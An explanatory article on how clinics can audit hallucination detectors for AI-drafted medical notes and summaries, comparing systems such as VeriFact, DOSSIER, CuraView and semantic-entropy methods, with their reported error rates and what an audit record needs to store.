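# Auditing hallucination detectors in clinical use: tracing unsupported statements back to the evidence

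## What is a hallucination detector, and why must a clinic be able to check its verdicts?

Large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now draft a good deal of clinical text, and they sometimes hallucinate. A hallucination is a generated claim that the source material does not support, because the source either contradicts it or does not address it. A hallucination detector compares generated claims with the source and flags the unsupported ones. Many detectors use a language model to make the comparison, so they make errors of their own.

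The source depends on what the tool does. An ambient scribe (or AI scribe) records a consultation, transcribes it and drafts a note or letter, so its source is the transcript of that visit. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* covers these tools in England. In *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, Stanciuc (2026) counts 27 of them in use there. A record summariser's source is the patient's hospital record, which can include years of notes, letters and test results, some of them out of date and some in conflict with each other. A tool that answers clinical questions draws on guidelines or research papers, so its source is the paper or the current edition of the guideline.

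### A worked example

Suppose a patient taking ramipril for blood pressure has developed a dry cough. The doctor says the drug is causing the cough and switches the patient to losartan, 50 mg once a day. The scribe's draft reads: "Ramipril stopped because of cough. Losartan 100 mg daily started. No history of kidney disease."

A claim is one checkable statement taken from generated text. Real notes put several claims in one sentence, so a detector usually has to split the text first. The *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework* from the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) describes ACUEval, a tool that uses a language model to split a summary into "atomic content units", facts that can't usefully be divided further, and check each one against the source document.

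For each claim, the detector searches the source for passages that might support or contradict it (retrieval). A model (the judge) then compares the claim with those passages and gives a verdict. The ramipril claim is supported. The losartan claim is contradicted, because the doctor said 50. The kidney disease claim is not addressed, because nobody mentioned it. A good detector flags both the losartan and kidney disease claims.

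A false alarm is a supported claim that the detector flags. For example, it might flag the ramipril claim because retrieval returned an earlier moment in the visit when the patient was still taking the drug. Someone would then spend a minute checking the claim. A miss is an unsupported claim that the detector passes. This would happen if the judge matched losartan to the transcript but did not compare the dose, and the record would then contain double the intended dose. Sensitivity is the share of unsupported claims that the detector flags, and precision is the share of flagged claims that are unsupported.

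An audit record is what the system stores for each verdict, so that somebody else can check it later. For the losartan claim it might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Losartan 100 mg daily started |
| Passages | Transcript at 6 min 42 s (doctor starts losartan, 50 mg once a day), plus every other passage that reached the judge, with its location |
| Verdict | Contradicted |
| Reason | The note gives 100 mg; the doctor said 50 mg |
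| Versions | Judge model and its instructions; retrieval settings; transcript file and date |

The passages given to the judge need the most care. If a system stores only the line it cites, nobody can later work out whether the judge received the decisive sentence but didn't use it, or never received it. Model and document versions matter because suppliers update models and hospitals amend letters, so a verdict that was right in March can look wrong against the record in June.

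### Unsupported is not the same as false

The claim about kidney disease is a hallucination even though it may well be true, because nobody asked about the disease, and the next doctor to read the note will assume that somebody did.

People also write statements that are true but unsupported. *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025) reports ratings by 22 attending physicians at the University of California, San Francisco, who read summaries of 100 hospital stays without knowing whether a doctor or a model had written each one. A doctor who looked after the patient may include a fact that never reached the notes, and a checker that has only the notes must call it unsupported. Transcripts have similar gaps. Rebecca Andrews, a physician at UConn Health quoted in TechTarget's *AI scribe note quality under question as adoption grows*, points to body language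 and hesitation, which clinicians notice but nobody says aloud.

The opposite case, in which a detector marks a false statement as supported, is more dangerous. Fortune (2025) reported on an NHS patient for whom an AI tool had produced false diagnoses, which the practice apparently failed to correct before they went into the patient's record. If a summariser later repeats one of those diagnoses, the detector will find the entry and return the verdict "supported". This verdict is correct by the detector's own definition, because it checks only whether a text matches its source. Even a perfect detector will therefore miss an error that is already in the record. A clinician who can see that the only support is one AI-drafted entry has at least a chance of asking where the diagnosis came from.

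### How often it happens

Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed count in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, which they believe is the largest manual evaluation of model-written clinical notes. They ran 18 experiments of 25 consultations each, nearly all from PriMock, a public set of mock primary-care consultations. In most experiments, GPT-4 wrote the notes under varying instructions. Fifty doctors were paid £5 a note to check them. Two doctors compared each note with the transcript, marking as a hallucination any sentence in the note that the transcript did not support, and as an omission any clinically relevant sentence in the transcript that the note left out. Senior clinicians settled disagreements.

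The doctors found hallucinations in 191 of 12,999 note sentences (1.47%). They rated 84 of these (44%) as major, meaning they could change the patient's diagnosis or management if left uncorrected. There was about one major hallucination for every five notes. The plan, which lists the next steps for colleagues and the patient, had more major hallucinations than any other section. Of all the hallucinations, 43% were fabrications and 30% were negations of clinically relevant facts. The rest mixed up topics or gave a cause that nobody had stated. Negations correspond roughly to the verdict "contradicted", and most of the others to "not addressed".

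Omissions came to 1,712 of 49,590 transcript sentences, or 3.45%, and the doctors rated 16.7% of them as major. A hallucination was therefore much more likely to be major than an omission was, but there were 286 major omissions and only 84 major hallucinations. This matters to anyone buying a detector, because a system that checks the claims in a note cannot find what the note leaves out. epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026), which covers a study in which physicians used AI-drafted text in 57% of 384 discharges, also gives missing details as the main concern.

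Asgari and colleagues then graded the major errors for harm on a five-level scale adapted from medical device certification. "Minor" covers inconvenience or a small, short-lived injury to one person. "Significant" and "considerable" come next, followed by "major" (here a grade of harm, not a type of error), which includes the death of one patient, and "catastrophic", which means death or permanent incapacity for several. They combined the grade with the likelihood of the error, from very low (under 1%) to very high (over 90%), to get an overall risk.

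The 1.47% is an average over good and bad set-ups, and one bad set-up accounts for more than a quarter of the hallucinations. In that one, the team had GPT-4 extract a list of facts before writing the note, and 25 notes contained 54 hallucinations. One of the better set-ups produced three. Another of the 18 experiments used notes that clinicians had written from the transcripts, and these contained slightly more hallucinations than the model's notes and fewer omissions. All the authors worked for Tortus AI, a London company whose product supplied the baseline instructions, though they declare no competing interests. This doesn't make the count wrong, but their more flattering conclusion, that the best set-ups make fewer errors than human note-takers, would benefit from confirmation by someone who doesn't sell such a system, especially since the human figures they cite come from an earlier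 study.

A far higher number comes from Bodanki and colleagues, in a medRxiv preprint of August 2026 that Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) summarises. They evaluated Epic IP Insights, a generative summariser inside the electronic health record, on 706 summaries from a seven-hospital health system. They used an automated detector to check each atomic content unit in the summaries. They developed the detector on 30 summaries and compared it with physicians' decisions on five more, where the two agreed on 96.95% of 295 units. In the remaining 671 summaries, the detector flagged 11.79% of 40,452 units, or about seven per summary.

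Yesil Science overstates this result when it says that "nearly one in eight clinical facts presented by the AI was fabricated". The count is of units that a detector flagged as unsupported. Some of those flags are presumably false alarms, and even a correctly flagged unit may be true. If the detector disagreed with physicians on about 3% of units throughout, the real rate of unsupported units could be between about 9% and 15%, though five summaries are weak evidence that it did. The result also depends heavily on the choice of source. The tool drew on an average of only 5.8% of the patient's available notes, so a claim with no support in those notes might have plenty in the other 94%.

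The gap between 1.47% and 11.79% more likely comes from the task (a whole record instead of one conversation), the product, the strictness of the definition and the use of an automated counter than from the unit of counting. The difference in units probably narrows the gap, because counting by sentence gives a higher rate than counting by fact, other things being equal. For example, a sentence with four facts, one of them unsupported, counts as one hallucinated sentence out of one, or as one hallucinated fact out of four.

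*Comparative quality, readability, and factual reliability of four publicly accessible chatbot systems* uses yet another unit, the whole answer. Reviewers checked 432 chatbot answers to questions about heart failure against the 2022 American heart failure guideline and other clinical evidence. They found hallucinations in 40 answers, counting each answer once however many errors it contained, and rates ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek to 14.8% for Perplexity. These were public chatbots giving patient education, which is quite different from a clinical tool supplied with a guideline. The scoping review *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare* does not pool results across its 21 sources, partly because they defined hallucination differently. That seems right, and it means a clinic that wants to know its own rate will have to measure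 it.

Percentages also hide what the errors are like. For Healthwatch England's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026), the statutory patient watchdog collected 44 stories from people who chose to write in. Such a sample cannot give a rate, and Healthwatch England itself considers it unclear whether scribes make more or fewer mistakes than clinicians do. The cases are instructive all the same. One patient's test result read "null demyelination", which means no sign of the nerve damage that underlies multiple sclerosis. The scribe dropped "null", and the summary told the patient that they had demyelination. The patient happened to be a health professional and caught it, and then heard that it was a typo. Stanciuc lists others from the same collection: a scribe replaced a prescribed drug with one of similar name, a summary left out a consultant's instruction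 to seek a repeat prescription for migraine medication, and another recorded a doctor's advice to continue Prozac when that doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed it. (Ontario's auditor general found incorrect, incomplete and invented content in tests of scribes there too, as Ars Technica's *Your doctor’s AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds* (2026) reported.)

A detector that compared these notes with their transcripts would catch some errors much more reliably than others. The Prozac advice should be easy to catch, since nothing in the conversation corresponds to it. The migraine instruction is an omission, so the detector has no claim to test. For the drug name and the lost "null", detection depends on which step introduced the error. If the transcript is correct and the error arose in the summary, the transcript contradicts the note and the detector can flag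 it. If the speech recognition got the word wrong, the transcript contains the same error as the note, and the verdict is "supported". Only a comparison with the prescription or the original test report would reveal the error.

### Why a score is not enough

There are good reasons not to accept a detector that reports only a single number, such as "97% of this note is supported", or a coloured flag with no evidence attached, though many buyers probably would.

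Hallucinated sentences are so rare that, at Asgari and colleagues' rate, a detector that never flagged anything would be correct on about 98.5% of sentences, yet useless. A good detector might catch 97% of hallucinated sentences and wrongly flag only 3% of sound ones. In 10,000 sentences, it would catch 143 of the 147 hallucinations and raise about 296 false alarms. About two-thirds of its flags would be wrong, and a reviewer who sees only the flag couldn't tell which, because an overall accuracy of 97% doesn't show whether the detector is right about a particular sentence.

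Rereading the note does not settle it either, because hallucinated sentences look like all the others. In an example from Andrews's own practice, reported by TechTarget, a patient said that she could try to eat more meat for protein, and the scribe inferred that she was vegetarian. Nothing in the sentence "patient is vegetarian" shows that it is unsupported, so a reader has to check it against what the patient said.

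Checking a statement against the full record can take hours. About one patient in five arrives with a chart of around 200,000 words, according to CU Anschutz, the University of Colorado's medical campus. Reading that at 250 words a minute takes more than 13 hours, and nobody will do it to check one line. Yet in a poll of 4,039 adults commissioned by Healthwatch England, 69% said they would be more comfortable with scribes if the professional committed to checking the content. A cited passage, which is the text the system gives as its evidence along with its location, reduces the reading to a few lines. Even the doctors in the study by Asgari and colleagues, who had only a single consultation to search, worked on a screen that highlighted the closest matching sentences.

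The people who maintain the detector need the passages for a different purpose, to find out why a verdict was wrong. Sebastian Fox and colleagues ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes for another August 2026 preprint, described in SmarterArticles' *The Third Listener* (2026). In one test scenario, the clinician suggested a thumb spica, a rigid splint for the base of the thumb, and then decided on a wrist brace instead. One scribe's note recorded the spica as applied. If a detector passed this claim, retrieval may have returned the first remark but not the correction, in which case the search needs work. Or the judge may have received both remarks and failed to account for the second cancelling the first, in which case a wider search would change nothing. The verdict "supported" doesn't show whether the evidence was missing, misplaced or misread.

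Rerunning the system later is a poor substitute for keeping the audit record. Yesil Science reports that when Bodanki and colleagues compared 385 pairs of regenerated summaries, only 37.9% of the pairs were identical in meaning. CHAI recommends testing whether a model inside the health record gives the same output for the same input, so that clinicians, auditors and regulators can rely on it. If a tool fails that test, only what the clinic saved at the time can reliably show which passages the judge had when it failed to flag the wrong dose.

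## How does a detector check a claim against a patient's record?

VeriFact, a research system from Stanford, is an unusually well-documented detector that checks text against a patient's own record. Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues described it in *VeriFact*, a January 2025 preprint whose final version appeared in NEJM AI that December.

One example is a 77-year-old man admitted to hospital with acute cholangitis, an infection of the bile ducts. A language model summarised his stay from the notes. According to the summary, he needed intubation (a breathing tube) and drugs to raise his blood pressure because his septic shock got worse. He was intubated, but for a different reason.

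### Splitting the text into claims

VeriFact first splits the summary into chunks of about 100 words or fewer, cutting where the subject changes. Then either a standard program splits each chunk into sentences, or a language model (Llama 3.1 70B) rewrites it as atomic claims, which are simple sentences that each state one relationship. One atomic claim from the cholangitis summary was "The patient was intubated due to worsening septic shock."

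The texts that Chung and colleagues used gave 4,182 sentences or 9,108 atomic claims, so a sentence held about 2.2 claims on average but got only one verdict. Sentence splitting also works poorly on clinicians' writing. In the human-written summaries, 19.8% of the sentences could not be true or false because they were list fragments, instructions, questions or remarks too vague to check. For atomic claims the figure was 0.4%, because the model tends to rewrite such text as full statements. But if the model turns a doctor's question into a statement, the detector will check a claim the doctor never made.

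Splitting can also create errors. One summary listed a chest X-ray, an ECG, CT scans and an echocardiogram, and then reported no sign of acute heart or lung disease, endocarditis or orbital cellulitis. The model that split the summary into claims paired tests with findings and produced the claim that the echocardiogram had shown no orbital cellulitis. An echocardiogram is an ultrasound of the heart, and orbital cellulitis is an infection around the eye, so no sensible record would support that claim. A detector that flagged it would attribute the splitter's mistake to the summary. An auditor can see that the splitter made the mistake only if the audit record keeps the original sentence next to the claim.

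### Turning the record into dated facts

VeriFact splits the patient's other notes in the same way and calls the results facts. It stores each one with its date and time, note type and author type. These facts can be false. If a doctor corrects a mistake in a later note, the mistake stays in the earlier one, and the search can still find it.

For each claim, the system searches these facts for the most relevant ones. Chung and colleagues compared three methods:

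- Dense retrieval uses a model to turn the claim and every fact into long lists of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The system takes the closest matches, which lets it connect "breathing tube" with "intubated".
- Hybrid retrieval adds a sparse search, which matches the words themselves, and merges the two sets of results. Exact wording matters for things like drug names, where two products can look alike to a dense search.
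- Reranking takes the hybrid results and passes them to another model, which reads the claim and each fact together and scores them again. This is more discriminating than comparing two lists of numbers, but it takes more computing, so the system does it only for the shortlist.

Clinicians copy a lot of text from one note to the next, so VeriFact removes exact duplicates before it passes the facts to the judge, but it leaves near-duplicates in. In the intubation example, two of the facts that reached the judge were identical except that one had "procedure" and the other "procedures", and each took a place that a more informative fact could have had.

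The number of facts retrieved per claim mattered more than any other setting. The team tried 5, 10, 25 and 50, and agreement with clinicians was still rising at 50, the most their hardware allowed. When extra facts changed a verdict, the new verdict usually matched the clinicians', so many of the errors at five facts came from missing evidence. Hybrid and reranked retrieval beat dense retrieval, and searching all of a patient's admissions beat searching only the current one. According to a blog summary of the NEJM AI paper, *Verifying Facts in Patient Care Documents Generated by Large Language Models* (2026), results were best with 100 sentences from the record, and small judges got worse when they had too many facts to read.

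The team also tried presenting the facts by relevance, by date, and by time before discharge. The choice made little difference, and they suggest that the judge was insensitive to order and dates. This would be a problem in a clinic, because a note that a patient takes ramipril is no longer good evidence once a doctor has stopped the drug. But the result doesn't prove that the judge ignores dates when they matter, because an average over thousands of statements could hide a real effect on the few that depend on a date.

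### The judge's verdict and reason

For the intubation claim, the judge had 23 facts. The four that Chung and colleagues print are all from nursing notes written four days and 15 hours before discharge. Two give a procedure as the reason for the tube, another records that the patient returned to intensive care with the tube in place, and the last records that staff removed it shortly afterwards. The verdict was "Not Supported", with the written explanation that the record showed intubation for procedures. A clinician can check that explanation against the four short facts, but would have to read the other 19 or the record itself to find out whether a doctor's note gives the shock as the reason.

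VeriFact's labels are "Supported", "Not Supported" and "Not Addressed". "Not Supported" is closest to the verdict "contradicted", but it also covers claims that the record supports only in part. VeriFact often confuses it with "Not Addressed". In the cholangitis summary, the system passed 27 of the 30 claims. It labelled the patient's history of cardiomyopathy "Not Supported" and his vomiting "Not Addressed", in both cases because the retrieved facts did not mention the condition.

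More generally, when a statement lacked support, VeriFact labeled it "Not Supported" more often than clinicians did, and one of its best configurations never returned "Not Addressed" for any sentence from a model-written summary. Merging the two labels raised agreement on human-written text by 10–15%. A clinic can therefore put more trust in VeriFact's detection of unsupported claims than in which of the two labels it assigns. The distinction matters because a contradicted claim needs correcting, while a claim that the record does not address may be new information that the clinician wants to keep.

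The NEJM AI version compared nine models as judges, and according to the blog, increasing model size from 8 billion to 70 billion parameters raised agreement by about 7%. Models that write out their reasoning before answering did better still. For the claim that a patient had come off the ventilator on hospital day 3, the larger reasoning model put the intubation and extubation in order and worked out the day, while the smaller one took the wording too literally.

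VeriFact runs its models at a low temperature, a setting that limits randomness. If the output is malformed, it tries again at a higher temperature, and it can keep raising the temperature until the model's sampling is quite random. Two verdicts from the same judge may therefore come from different temperatures, so the audit record should include the temperature used for each to help anyone trying to reproduce them.

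### How well VeriFact agrees with clinicians

The test used 100 patients from MIMIC-III, a public collection of de-identified hospital records from Boston, mainly intensive care notes and radiology and cardiology reports. For each patient, the team took the doctor's account of the stay from the discharge summary and had Llama write another from the notes. The team split these accounts into sentences and atomic claims, for a total of 13,290 statements in the preprint and 13,070 in the published version.

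Twenty-five clinicians, who were all study authors, labelled the statements without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. Each statement received three labels, and the labelling took 1,618 hours, or about two and a half minutes per label. The majority label became the reference standard. For 478 statements in the preprint, all three labels differed, and additional physicians settled those.

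In the preprint's abstract, Chung and colleagues suggest that VeriFact exceeds the average clinician at fact-checking. However, they compare VeriFact's best agreement with this consensus on sentences, 92.7%, with the best agreement between clinicians on atomic claims, 88.5%. On atomic claims, VeriFact reached 88.8%, almost the same as the clinicians. On sentences, the clinicians agreed with each other 84.7% of the time, eight points below VeriFact.

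Even these pairs of figures measure different things. The clinicians' figure is how often two individuals agree, while VeriFact's is how often it agrees with a consensus, which is easier to agree with because the vote removes many individual slips. When three clinicians split two to one, two of the three possible pairs disagree, but only one of the three clinicians disagrees with the majority. The rate of disagreement with the majority is therefore about half the rate between pairs. Pairs disagreed on 11.5% of atomic claims, so the average clinician on the panel must have disagreed with the consensus on only about 6%.

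That calculation overstates how well panel members agree with the consensus, since each member's own vote helped determine it. A fairer comparison is with a clinician who had no vote. If disagreements fall at random across the statements, that clinician would match the consensus on about 93% of atomic claims. If the disagreements all come from a few statements on which each clinician is equally likely to vote either way, the figure falls to 88.5%.

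| Statements from model-written summaries | Two clinicians agree | VeriFact matches consensus | Average panel member matches consensus | Clinician outside the panel matches consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic claims | 88.5% | 88.8% | about 94% | 88.5% to about 93% |
| Sentences | 84.7% | 92.7% | about 92% | 84.7% to about 90% |

The last two columns are estimates calculated from the first. They put VeriFact at the low end of the clinicians' range on atomic claims and slightly above that range on sentences. "About as good as one clinician" is a fair summary of the preprint. VeriFact's figures are probably a little high, because they come from the best of many configurations, and the team chose that configuration using the same statements they scored it on.

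According to the blog summary, VeriFact's best agreement rises to 93.2% in the NEJM AI paper, again compared with 88.5% between clinicians. If both figures are for atomic claims, VeriFact's agreement is now at the top of the range for an outside clinician.

The published version also explains some of the gap between sentences and atomic claims. The preprint always split the summary and the record in the same way, so a judge checking sentences was also given sentences from the record, and 50 sentences contain much more information than 50 atomic claims. When the researchers varied the two separately, checking atomic claims against whole sentences from the record worked better. They suspect that splitting the record loses the links between events, such as which drug a doctor started for which infection.

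High agreement also says little about how many unsupported claims VeriFact catches, since most statements in the model-written summaries were supported.

Agreement was much lower on human-written text. Two clinicians agreed on 73.3% of atomic claims and 66.6% of sentences. VeriFact matched the consensus on 79.2% and 78.5%, even with the two negative labels merged. The doctors who wrote these summaries had talked to the patient and read notes from other wards, none of which is in MIMIC-III. Chung and colleagues infer that if a clinician edits a model's draft and adds information that isn't in the notes, VeriFact's agreement on atomic claims would drop from 88.8% towards 79.2%. It would make sense to run a detector like this before the clinician edits the draft, or at least to record which claims the clinician added.

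### When clinicians disagree about unsupported claims

Clinicians usually disagreed about the unsupported claims that a detector is meant to find. When at least one clinician had labelled a statement from model-written text "Not Supported", pairs of clinicians agreed 34.0% of the time for atomic claims and 31.4% for sentences.

Much of this comes from how the statements were selected. A single "Not Supported" vote puts a statement in this group, so the group includes every statement that a clinician marked that way by mistake and excludes every statement that all three clinicians passed. When the vote splits two to one, only one of the three pairs of clinicians agrees, which gives 33% agreement. Three excellent clinicians reading a summary with no errors would therefore show about that much agreement on the few statements where one of them made a mistake.

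The result shows that unanimous votes of "Not Supported" were rare, because many of them would have raised the average well above a third. By contrast, the human-written summaries contained many statements that were plainly absent from the notes. For those of these statements that at least one clinician had labelled "Not Addressed", agreement was 45.7% for atomic claims and 50.7% for sentences.

Whether a flag in a model-written summary counts as a correct detection or a false alarm may depend on which three clinicians labeled the statement. An auditor should check the individual votes, which are in the public dataset, before changing the detector because a flag was scored as a false alarm.

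### What an auditor can replay from VeriFact

The August 2026 version of the dataset *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026) contains much of a complete audit record. It has the original summaries, the claims, the clinicians' individual labels and the patients' notes. For 54 configurations of the system, it also has the facts the judge received for each check, the verdict, the written reason, the exact model and the retrieval settings.

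With these files, an auditor could read the facts the judge was given for the intubation claim and decide whether the verdict follows from them. They could also give the same facts to a different judge, or compare the facts that two search methods found, to begin testing retrieval and judgement separately. For some judges, the release also includes the intermediate reasoning. That reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its verdict, but the list of facts is useful either way.

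Hospitals could keep audit records like these but can't publish them, because the records would be full of patient data and would need the same protection as the notes. Researchers need approved access even to MIMIC-III, which is de-identified.

### Turning a claim into a database query

Vital signs, laboratory results and drug doses are usually stored in tables, so a detector can check a claim about them with a database query. *DOSSIER* (Zhang, Nagesh and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that does this. One of its example claims is that a patient had at least three diastolic blood pressure readings below 60 after first being prescribed a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure.

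DOSSIER first identifies the medical terms in the claim and matches them to codes in a standard vocabulary, so that "blood thinner" and "anticoagulant" get the same code. A language model then receives the claim, the codes and the column headings of the tables, but none of the patient's data. It writes a database query in SQL that finds the time of the first vasopressor and selects every later diastolic reading below 60. It also outputs the number of rows the claim requires, here three or more.

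The query runs on the hospital's own computer, where it can also use general medical knowledge that the team took from PubMed abstracts, such as "warfarin is a blood thinner". The rows that the query returns are the evidence. The verdict is "True" (supported) if there are three or more rows, "False" (contradicted) if there are one or two, and "Not Enough Information" (not addressed) if there are none.

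Zhang and colleagues tested DOSSIER on 4,250 claims about 100 hospital admissions in MIMIC-III. They generated the claims from 20 templates based on questions that doctors and nurses had asked. DOSSIER gave the right verdict on 75.1% of them, but only 55.0% without the medical codes and the store of knowledge. A small medical language model that read the retrieved rows itself reached 37.3%, although the result for a 7-billion-parameter model from that period is weak evidence of how current models would do.

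An auditor can replay this kind of check exactly, because the same query on the same tables returns the same rows even if the language model has since changed. One verdict in four is wrong, so someone will need to review the queries and their results. Someone who knows SQL can see whether the query used the wrong drug code or compared the wrong dates, and a doctor who doesn't know SQL can still see from the rows if they are for the wrong drug.

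The verdict "Not Enough Information" needs more care because DOSSIER returns it in several situations. The query may have failed to run, though this happened with fewer than 3% of queries. The tables may have no blood pressure readings at all. They may also have 40 readings after the vasopressor, all above 60, which would make the claim false. Zhang and colleagues chose the cautious verdict because staff may not record everything that happens. That is reasonable for a drug somebody might have given in an ambulance, but much less so for the blood pressure of a patient on continuous monitoring. To distinguish these cases, an audit record would have to store any error message and the number of readings before the query filtered them.

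DOSSIER is also limited to what the tables contain. They may show when a patient was on a ventilator, but the reason is usually in a clinical note, so a query would be little help in detecting the false claim about septic shock.

### Building a graph of the patient's record

*CuraView* (Ye, He and colleagues, 2026) instead builds a knowledge graph for each patient, which is a network of entries such as diagnoses, drugs, test results and procedures, joined by labelled links such as "prescribed" or "result of". A language model extracts the entries and links from the record. The graph is meant to help when a single claim depends on facts in different places, such as a drug in one table and an allergy in another, which an ordinary text search may not bring together.

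CuraView checks whole sentences. For each one, it finds the 20 entries closest in meaning, adds everything directly linked to them, and gives this evidence to a judge, which compares it with the sentence and assigns one of four grades. E1 means the record supports the sentence explicitly, and E2 means it does so indirectly, for example when long-term metformin implies diabetes. E1 and E2 both correspond to "supported", E3 to "not addressed", and E4 to "contradicted".

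The separate grade for indirect support is a good idea. Doctors also prescribe metformin for other conditions, such as polycystic ovary syndrome, so a reviewer would want to know that a "supported" diagnosis of diabetes rests on a prescription.

The software then checks that the parts of the answer are consistent. For a sentence graded E4, the answer must give a reason that cites the conflicting evidence, and for one graded E3, it must explain why the sentence is a problem. If the answer breaks a rule, CuraView tries again, up to three times.

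Ye and colleagues tested CuraView on discharge summaries for 50 patients, which contained 1,103 sentences. A language model had planted errors in the summaries, such as changing a dose of aspirin from 81 mg to 325 mg. CuraView found 90.9% of the planted contradictions (its sensitivity), and 76.5% of the sentences it graded E4 were contradictions (its precision).

These results come from a much easier setting than a clinic. The judge was trained on the same kinds of errors it was tested on, because the same error-planting system produced both sets of examples. Planted errors were also common, since the system rewrites 40% of suitable sentences by default. Real hallucinations are far rarer, so precision in a clinic would probably be much lower.

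Most of CuraView's gain over a detector that uses ordinary text search seems to have come from training its judge, so the evidence for the graph itself is weaker than the headline comparison suggests. Ye and colleagues report an F1 score, which combines sensitivity and precision, of 0.831 for CuraView and 0.639 for the text-search detector, and they present the difference as the contribution of the graph. But CuraView used a judge they had trained for the task, while the text-search detector used Qwen3-Plus, a commercial model without that training. When they ran CuraView with Qwen3-Plus as the judge, its F1 for all planted errors was 0.658, barely above the text-search detector's score.

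An auditor who has the saved graph can trace a verdict from the sentence to the entries and links behind it, which Ye and colleagues call an evidence chain. Because a language model built the graph, the auditor also has to compare its entries with the original record. The average patient's graph has about 28 entries, including six or seven laboratory results, whereas an intensive care patient can have hundreds of laboratory measurements. Taking the 20 closest entries and all their neighbours must often return most of a graph that small. If the judge did not see the decisive test result, the model probably left it out when building the graph, and a wider search of the graph would not find it.

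When an answer still breaks CuraView's consistency rules after the last retry, the software keeps the answer and logs the violation. An auditor looking for errors can sensibly start by using that log to find contradictions reported without any conflicting evidence cited.

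## Can a model's own signals and citations serve as evidence?

VeriFact, DOSSIER and CuraView all give a reviewer something from the record to check. Many other detectors do not use the record and instead compute a score from signals from the model that wrote the text, such as whether it gives the same answer when asked again. This makes them attractive where there is nothing to search, for example when a chatbot answers a medical question from memory.

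### Asking the model again

A language model picks each word partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. SelfCheckGPT, which Manakul, Liusie and Gales introduced in 2023, uses this variation to look for hallucinations. The assumption is that a model will repeat a fact it has learned, while invented details will change from one answer to the next.

SelfCheckGPT splits the main answer into sentences and compares each one with all the other answers. According to *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025), the comparison can use similarity of wording, word statistics, a model that recognises contradictions, or a language model asked whether the sentence holds. SelfCheckGPT then scores each sentence and counts those above a threshold as hallucinations.

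Differences in wording can make this misleading, because "stopped because of a cough" and "discontinued due to coughing" mean the same thing. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, therefore group the answers by meaning. Two answers go in the same group if each implies the other. Semantic entropy measures how widely the answers spread across the groups. The simplest version only needs to count them, and *HalluScan* (2026) gives the formula:

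H = −Σ p(k) log p(k), where p(k) is the share of answers in group k

Dividing the entropy H by the logarithm of the number of sampled answers puts it on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose a model answers a dosing question ten times, and six answers give 50 mg, three give 25 mg and one gives 100 mg. The normalised entropy is 0.39. It would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and 1 if all ten differed.

Farquhar and colleagues tested this on 30 combinations of models and question sets, including one on the life sciences. They report the AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher error score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790, and the best alternative they tried reached 0.698.

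They designed the method to detect "confabulations", answers that are wrong and also arbitrary. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gave the right variant of a protein and sometimes the wrong one. They state that the method does not help when a model is systematically wrong.

It can also raise false alarms. In one test, some answers gave a launch date as 1998 and others as 1 October 1998. The method put them in separate groups because the year alone does not imply the day. Such differences are common in clinical text. "Losartan 50 mg" does not imply "losartan 50 mg once a day", though a doctor would see no disagreement.

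### Tests on medical questions

In *Measuring large language model uncertainty in women's health using semantic entropy*, Penny-Dimri, Bachmann and colleagues (2025) tested semantic entropy on questions about women's health. It reached an AUROC of 0.76, against 0.62 for perplexity, which measures how improbable an answer's wording is under the model's own probabilities. In a separate validation by clinical experts, semantic entropy reached 0.97. However, the method grouped answers by meaning successfully in only 30% of cases, so it is hard to know what the score measured in the rest.

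A model's probabilities can help identify wrong answers even without repeated answers. In *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, the probability a model assigned to its answer distinguished correct from incorrect answers to licensing exam questions with an AUROC of 0.82 for GPT-4 and 0.87 for GPT-4o. Exam answers are short and fixed, though, while a sentence in a visit note can have a low probability simply because there were many good ways to write it.

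*Hallucination filtering in radiology vision-language models using discrete semantic entropy* (2026) tests the effect of withholding high-entropy answers. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, both now old models, answered 706 questions about medical images with 51.7% and 54.8% accuracy, respectively. After the filter removed every question with an entropy above 0.3, accuracy on the rest rose to 76.3% and 63.8%. The abstract calls this "reliable hallucination detection", which overstates the result. The counts below are calculated from the reported percentages.

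| | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers before filtering | 341 | 319 |
| Wrong answers the filter removed | 262 | 138 |
| Wrong answers that got through | 79 | 181 |
| Right answers the filter removed | 110 | 69 |

The filter missed 23% of GPT-4o's wrong answers and 57% of GPT-4.1's. GPT-4.1 was slightly more accurate overall, but when it was wrong, it was much more likely to repeat the same answer. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* also found that o1, DeepSeek-R1 and other models were overconfident, as measured by the agreement between their repeated answers, on clinical problems they often got wrong.

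### Why a consistent error passes

If a model gives the same answer every time, the entropy is zero whether the answer is right or wrong. *SAC3* (2023) pointed this out soon after SelfCheckGPT appeared.

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested semantic entropy on science and trivia questions. It called an error self-consistent if the model's main answer was wrong and 15 further samples all meant the same thing. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied between samples, but only 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent errors, which is about as good as guessing or worse.

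That collapse was close to inevitable, since Tan and colleagues selected these errors because they don't vary between samples, then tested a detector that measures variation. Two of their other results are more informative. Detectors trained on the model's internal activations don't compare samples, but they also did worse on self-consistent errors, with AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.86 instead of 0.86 to 0.96. Across nine models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, the larger ones made far fewer varying errors but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more. If that pattern continues, sampling will catch a smaller share of errors as models grow.

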